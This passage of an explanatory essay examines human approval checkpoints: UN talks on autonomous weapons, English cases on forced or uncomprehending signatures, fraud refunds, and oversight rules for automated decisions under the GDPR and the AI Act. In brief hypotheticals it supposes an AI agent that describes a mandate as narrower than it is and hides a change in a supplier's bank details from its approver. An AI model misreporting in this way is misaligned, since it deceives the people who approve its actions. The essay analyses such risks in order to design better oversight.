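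The South Korean magazine *Hankyoreh 21* (2026) followed that session, which ended on 4 September. Russia, India and Israel said that terms such as "explainability" and "traceability" were unclear. Turkey argued that nobody could realistically demand absolute predictability from a system that learns. Pakistan replied that it wasn't asking for that. Italy said that people who understand how a system reaches its results can better find and correct its biases. All four terms were removed from the final report.

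The same was true of the limit on the number of engagements and the rule against substantial changes to a weapon's targets or mission unless a human made or approved them. That rule was the closest thing in the draft to an approval checkpoint.

The delegates also argued over word order. Portugal and Pakistan wanted "human judgement and control", because "control and human judgement" might allow a machine to exercise control. *Hankyoreh 21* reports that the United States and others got "human control" removed. Pakistan had explained the difference between judgement and control a year earlier. Judgement means deciding whether the target is lawful, whether the harm to civilians would be excessive and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. Control means being able to act on those decisions by starting, stopping or changing the attack. An officer with 20 seconds may have control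 but has little chance to exercise judgement.

The adopted report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that "capable" makes this description broad. A weapon that could work alone may fall under it even if an officer normally approves each strike. But if a weapon can't fire until somebody clicks, a state could argue that the click is an intervention and that the rules don't apply. The 2024 wording about nominal input would have blocked that argument.

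Human Rights Watch thought the report didn't fully reflect the progress of the talks but was enough to start negotiations, according to *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Support for international controls was broad. In October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

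The parties to the convention met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. On 21 November, the conference instead gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. The Swiss government called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

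## How does the law treat an approval that was forced or not understood?

States still disagree about what an officer must understand before approving a strike, but courts have long had to answer similar questions about ordinary signatures. Banks and sellers regularly ask courts to enforce documents that someone signed without reading, or because a relative insisted. Most of the cases below come from English law, where judges have designed a checkpoint for both problems.

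### Signing without reading

In *L'Estrange v F Graucob Limited* (1934), a café owner had ordered a cigarette machine and signed the seller's form without reading it. The machine didn't work properly, but the court held her to a clause in small print that excluded every implied warranty. Lord Justice Scrutton said that, unless there has been fraud or misrepresentation, it is "wholly immaterial" whether the person who signs a contract has read it.

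This rule lets a seller rely on the buyer's signature without having to find out what she understood. It is harsher than Dougherty's view that people take responsibility for terms they choose not to read, because Dougherty applies this only to terms of reasonable length. UK law has since softened the rule for consumers, who can now escape an unfair term whether or not they read it.

A seller who misdescribes a document also loses the rule's protection, even if the mistake is innocent. In a later case reproduced by Trans-Lex, a shop assistant told a customer that a form excluded liability for certain risks, such as damage to beads and sequins. The form actually excluded liability for any damage, so the shop could not rely on it. By the same reasoning, if a company's AI agent describes a mandate as narrower than it is, the company might be unable to hold the user to the full text.

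English law has a defence called *non est factum* (Latin for "not my deed") for people who were badly mistaken about what they signed. Connell explains in *Not My Doctrine?* that it originally protected only blind and illiterate people who, without being careless, had relied on someone else's seriously flawed explanation.

The courts have kept the defence narrow. In *Saunders v Anglia Building Society (Gallie v Lee)*, Mrs Gallie, an elderly woman, agreed to give her house to her nephew so that he could raise money, as long as she could live there for life. She couldn't find her glasses, so she signed the document without reading it. It actually transferred the house to her nephew's friend, Mr Lee, who mortgaged it to a building society and then fell behind on the payments.

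The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled against Mrs Gallie in 1970. Under *Saunders v Anglia Building Society*, a signer can have a document declared void on this ground only if the transaction is essentially different from the one she intended, and she either cannot read or, through no fault of her own, cannot understand the document without an explanation. Mrs Gallie had meant to transfer her house so that others could borrow against it, and the document did that, although it named the wrong person.

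She could still have cancelled her agreement with Mr Lee, because he had misled her. The building society had deceived nobody, so it could rely on her signature even though Mr Lee could not. A controller who mistakes a deposit on a building for a tax payment would probably fail with this defence too, because she can read and meant to send roughly that amount of money.

### Duress and undue influence

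People who sign under pressure have more protection, at least against whoever applied it. In the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), Lord Nicholls explained that duress once covered little more than physical violence. Courts later developed the doctrine of undue influence to cover other unacceptable ways of getting someone's agreement. It applies to unlawful threats, where it now overlaps with duress, and to abuse of a relationship of trust. For example, a husband who manages the family's money can abuse his wife's trust without threatening her.

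Someone who claims undue influence normally has to prove it. If she shows that she trusted the other person with her finances and that the transaction needs explaining, the court will usually infer undue influence unless the other person offers a good explanation. A birthday present doesn't need explaining, but giving away a house may. For some relationships, such as doctor and patient, the court presumes that one person had influence over the other. It doesn't presume this for marriage, because spouses often have good reasons to give each other large benefits.

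These rules allow a court to consider how a person came to sign, but they apply most easily between the victim and the person who pressured her. If a husband pressures his wife into signing a mortgage, the bank that receives it is in the position of the innocent recipient in the philosophers' examples, and the court must decide whether the bank can enforce the mortgage against her house.

### The Etridge checkpoint

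*Etridge* combined eight appeals, seven of them by wives whose banks wanted to take their homes. Each wife had offered her share of the home as security for the debts of her husband or his business, and later said he had pressured or misled her into signing.

The House of Lords held that a bank must take precautions whenever a wife guarantees her husband's debts, even if nothing seems wrong. The same applies to other guarantors whose relationship with the borrower isn't commercial, such as a junior employee who, in an earlier case, had offered her flat as security for her employer's overdraft. Banks were not asked to detect pressure, because Lord Nicholls thought that questioning every wife about her marriage would be intrusive, expensive and inconclusive.

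The bank can hold a private meeting with the wife, explain the risk and urge her to get legal advice. Banks avoid these meetings because customers might later claim that the manager had promised them something. They usually rely on a solicitor instead, and the procedure is then as follows:

1. The bank writes to the wife directly. It explains that it wants a solicitor's confirmation so that she can't dispute the documents later, and asks her to choose the solicitor.
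2. The bank sends the solicitor the purpose and terms of the loan and the husband's existing debts. If he won't allow this, the loan can't go ahead.
3. If the bank suspects that he has misled or pressured her, it tells her solicitor why.
4. The solicitor meets the wife in person, without her husband. In plain language, the solicitor explains how much she might owe, that she could lose her home or go bankrupt, and that the decision is hers alone.
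5. The solicitor asks whether she wants to proceed, or would rather negotiate, for instance for a lower limit on what she might owe. If she agrees, the solicitor confirms to the bank in writing that she has received this advice.

If the bank skips the procedure and the wife proves undue influence, she can have the mortgage set aside. If the bank follows it but the solicitor advises her badly, she can sue the solicitor, but the bank can normally still take the house. It loses this protection if it knew, or should have realized, that she had not received proper advice.

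The UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards (Appellant) v One Savings Bank Plc (Respondent)* (2025) extended the rule to loans that are only partly for one partner's benefit. A couple had borrowed 384,000 pounds together, but the bank knew that 39,500 pounds was meant to pay off the man's own debts. The lower courts had looked at the loan as a whole and treated it as joint borrowing. The Supreme Court held that a bank must follow the procedure if more than a trivial amount of the loan is for one partner's debts, and ruled for the woman because the bank had not done so.

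### Does it work?

The Etridge procedure tests comprehension much better than a signature on a form does. The solicitor has the relevant figures, explains the worst outcome and can answer questions. Lord Bingham, another of the judges, expected the procedure to eliminate or nearly eliminate the risk that a husband had misled his wife about the facts.

He expected it to do less against coercion, saying only that it would reduce the risk enough that the bank could properly lend. A woman may fully understand that she could lose her home and still sign because she is afraid of her husband. The private meeting gives her a chance to tell someone, but she can't hide a refusal, because her husband won't get his loan and may well guess why. In a coercion-resistant election, by contrast, a voter can appear to obey and then secretly vote as she likes.

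The procedure also depends on the solicitor's signature. For *Commerce over care* (2025), Rowan interviewed 22 solicitors in 2018 about how they advised people in this position. Seventeen worked through a checklist from the lender, and 15 said it wasn't their job to judge whether the client should go ahead. Only two said they had ever advised a client against going ahead, and only two said they raised the state of the client's relationship.

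Rowan asked 12 of the solicitors what they would do if a colleague saw the client, visibly upset, leaving the building with her husband after signing. Seven said they would most likely send the bank their confirmation without contacting her again. Several suggested she might be crying about something else, such as the death of a dog, and one mentioned hay fever. Another solicitor said he would reassure husbands beforehand that he wasn't going to talk their wives out of signing.

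The sample is small, almost all the solicitors specialized in commercial work, and Rowan didn't observe any meetings. The interviews can't show how many coerced wives the procedure fails to help, but they suggest that many solicitors treat it as the formality Lord Nicholls said it must not become. He may be partly responsible, because he told solicitors to refuse to act only when it is "glaringly obvious" that the wife is being "grievously wronged".

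Rowan thinks solicitors should ask more about the client's circumstances and get training on economic abuse, but accepts that even good advice can't protect every victim. If a solicitor refuses to confirm the advice, the husband may blame his wife and hurt her, or take her to a less careful solicitor. A better checkpoint would let her stop the loan without her husband finding out. For example, the bank could present the refusal as its own decision, but it would need to give a reason he would believe.

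### Authorized but deceived

The Etridge procedure would not protect the controller in the wire-transfer example, because it doesn't apply to commercial relationships. Payments have their own rules, and much depends on whether the customer "authorized" the payment. Under UK regulations, a bank must refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day after learning of it. Those regulations don't require the bank to refund a customer whom a criminal deceived into authorizing the payment.

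The UK Supreme Court's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023) concerned payments that a customer approved because she had been deceived. In 2018, a fraudster claiming to work with the police persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband that their savings were at risk and had to be moved to "safe accounts". Mrs Philipp went to her branch twice and sent 700,000 pounds in total to the United Arab Emirates. Barclays telephoned her before making each payment, and both times she confirmed that she wanted to go ahead.

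More warnings didn't help either. A police officer visited the couple before the first transfer and told them she believed someone was defrauding them, but the fraudster persuaded them not to cooperate with her. After the police contacted Barclays, it froze the account and blocked a third payment, of 250,000 pounds. The couple then tried to get the block lifted by falsely claiming that they had an urgent contractual payment to make. The freeze saved that money because the couple couldn't lift it themselves, whereas they could answer a confirmation call with the fraudster's story.

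Mrs Philipp argued that Barclays should not have paid if it had reasonable grounds to think she was being defrauded. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a bank must promptly carry out a payment its customer has authorized, whether or not the payment is wise. The court said it was for Parliament to decide whether banks should compensate victims. Guildhall Chambers (2023), whose barristers represented Mrs Philipp, reports that the court let her continue with a separate claim about the bank's failure to recover the money. Barclays had first tried to recall it about two months after she reported the fraud.

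The rule is different when an employee or director gives the instruction on a company's behalf. If the bank has reasonable grounds to believe that person is trying to defraud the company, it must make inquiries before paying. Otherwise it might make a payment that the company, its real customer, has not authorized. Suspicion alone doesn't create this duty, and in one case the court accepted that a bank need not be an "amateur detective".

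The controller acts for a company, so this exception could matter to her employer. If a bank employee heard the man threatening her daughter, the company could argue that the bank should have realized the approval wasn't what the company wanted. This argument might fail, because the decided cases concern dishonest agents rather than frightened ones. If the bank noticed nothing, it could rely on the two signatures, and the company would probably bear the loss unless it recovered the money from the man.

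### Reimbursing victims

Parliament had already acted by the time the Supreme Court gave its judgment. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse consumers, very small businesses and small charities tricked by criminals into authorizing certain payments. The cap is 85,000 pounds per claim, and the victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. Banks can deduct up to 100 pounds and may refuse customers who didn't take enough care. Mrs Philipp would still get nothing under these rules, because they exclude international payments.

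The UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026) reports that victims got back 88% of the money lost in eligible scams during the first 18 months, a total of 316 million pounds. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, gives a lower rate because it also counts losses that the rules exclude, such as payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. On this broader measure, reimbursement rose from 54% to 65%.

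Frontier also found that the value of these scams was 21% lower in the policy's first year than in 2023, a fall of about 73 million pounds a year. Firms spent an extra 44 to 56 million pounds a year on preventing fraud and administering the rules, which leaves an estimated net benefit of 17 to 29 million pounds a year.

The rules probably caused part of this fall. Receiving banks had a new reason to look for criminals among their own customers, and fraud fell most at the firms where it had been highest. But firms with unusually bad figures often improve anyway, and the policy applied to every firm at once, so Frontier had no comparison group. It also couldn't count scams that victims hadn't yet discovered.

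Some worried that customers would become careless if they expected a refund. The PSR sees no sign of this, since firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care, but that figure also depends on how strictly firms apply the standard. Only 24% of consumers had heard of the policy, so most had no reason to change their behaviour yet.

The rules have a larger gap for people who pay under threat. Frontier describes a scam as a payment that goes to someone the customer didn't intend to pay, or serves a purpose she didn't intend. A woman who pays a blackmailer knows whom she is paying and why, so her payment doesn't seem to fit this description, although she deserves at least as much sympathy as someone who was deceived. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) sets December 2026 as the date for a formal consultation on the rules.

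The European Union has taken a narrower approach. In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on a new Payment Services Regulation. Under it, a bank must refund a customer who approved a payment because a fraudster pretended to be the bank, if she reports the fraud to the police and the bank. Banks must also check that the payee's name matches the account number, and bear the loss if they fail to take required precautions. An online platform that ignores warnings about fraudulent content may have to repay banks that reimbursed the victims. The impersonation refund would not have helped the Philipps, because the fraudster who deceived them claimed to represent public authorities.

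### When a person approves a decision about someone else

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, allowed by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person usually has a right to human review.

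Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to add a human approver. If one click from that approver were enough to exempt a decision, the article would protect hardly anyone.

Uber closed the accounts of several drivers whom it accused of fraud. It said its software only flagged suspicious activity, and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account. A lower Dutch court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. The employees had not spoken to the drivers in person, and Uber hadn't explained their qualifications. Uber maintained that people had made the decisions.

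The court therefore wanted evidence of what the reviewers had done, beyond the fact that two of them had approved. The California judge in the Cigna case took a similar view of doctors who merely push a button. Later in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score. A company that produces scores therefore can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by leaving the final decision to a lender's employee.

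The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and the government can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The test makes it harder for a company to rely on an approval given without real review. But the Act also lets companies make most automated decisions without meeting one of the GDPR's exceptions, as long as they inform people and let them contest the result. The strictest limits now apply mainly to sensitive data, such as health records.

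Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead regulates the design of the system. Providers of high-risk AI, such as software that ranks job applicants, must build it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override its decisions and stop it. For some systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Another article requires organizations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

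These provisions cover comprehension much more than coercion. An employee who risks dismissal whenever she disagrees with an algorithm is still technically able to override it. She could argue that an employer who punishes her for doing so has not given her the necessary authority, but this is not explicit in either article. Under the Act's original timetable, Article 14 would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

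### Blaming the nearest person

An approval that was forced or not understood can protect the people who designed the checkpoint. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares human operators to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the operator of a complicated automated system may take the blame for events they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

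One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel made it appear closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, although the panel had misled them. An approver whose screen shows the wrong payee is in much the same position.

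Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots stalled the plane. They made serious errors, but the automation that handed them control in an emergency had also left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

Some operators may deserve blame. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver watched a television programme on her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber. American crash investigators blamed her inattention, but they also criticized Uber for failing to supervise its drivers properly or guard against the complacency that automation encourages.

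Elish's argument holds even if the driver was at fault. Several people can be at fault for the same death, and blaming the driver is no reason to overlook a company that gave her a monotonous job and didn't check whether she was doing it. Signed approvals could make this mistake more common, because the record of a bad payment includes the controller's name and the exact second she approved it, but may not include the manager who sent her 300 requests that day.

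### Do oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, whose 2022 article the previous section mentioned, makes a related criticism of the rules themselves. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made without a human, some require that officials be free to depart from the algorithm's advice, and others require "meaningful" human involvement.

All three approaches rely on officials to tell when an algorithm is wrong, but officials who can override it often reject good advice as well as bad. The policies give false reassurance and let an agency blame the official when a flawed algorithm fails.

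Green would require agencies to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the oversight works. The public or its elected representatives would then review the case before the agency could use the algorithm.

One reply is that human review also gives people a hearing. A driver who loses his account can give a reviewer an explanation that the software may not have taken into account. This supports the right to contest a decision afterwards more than it supports routine approval beforehand, when the reviewer often has only the information the algorithm used. Green's criticism is strongest against routine approval.

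Courts can also refuse to accept empty approvals, as the Amsterdam court did, but the drivers had to lose their accounts and sue first, and most people in their position won't. Green's proposal would catch the problem earlier, but agencies can produce poor evidence, and a public review can become a formality. His standard could also block an algorithm that makes fewer mistakes than the officials it would replace, so an agency should have to compare the two.

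### Who should bear the loss?

When a criminal has disappeared with the money, the law has to make someone else bear the loss. English courts have tended to leave it with the approver or the company she acts for, as *L'Estrange* and *Philipp* show. This approach is cheap to administer and gives people a reason to read what they sign. But Mrs Philipp already had a strong reason to be careful, since the money was most of the couple's savings, and making her bear the loss could not have made her see through the fraud. An employee like the controller couldn't repay 2.4 million dollars, so holding her liable would mostly ruin her without compensating the company.

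Placing the loss on the relying party works better when that party has information the approver lacks. A bank can see that an account opened last week has received money from 20 strangers, while each of those strangers sees only one payment. The British results suggest that banks act on such information when they have to pay for failures. But they may also delay or refuse honest payments, and Frontier found some signs of this. Liability does less to improve a bank's behaviour if the approver was under threat and the payment looked normal. The remaining argument for making the bank pay is then that it can spread a rare loss over many customers.

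The system's provider is usually the only one who can fix the approval screen. If an agent hides a change in a supplier's bank details, the provider can correct this for every customer at once, whereas telling each approver to be more careful will achieve little. Yet providers are often the hardest to hold liable. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, cover software, but only for harm such as injury, damaged property and lost personal data. They don't cover a company's purely financial losses. The European Commission abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

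The parties can share the loss. The British rules split it between two banks, and a similar scheme for AI agents could divide it according to what each party could have prevented. The provider would pay for dangers its screen concealed, and the bank for warning signs it ignored. The approver's side would pay if she had a clear screen, enough time and a real chance to refuse. For now, a company that wants its provider to share the loss has to negotiate this in the contract. If it signed the provider's standard terms without reading them, it may find that they exclude such claims, and an English court would enforce the exclusion unless it was unreasonable.
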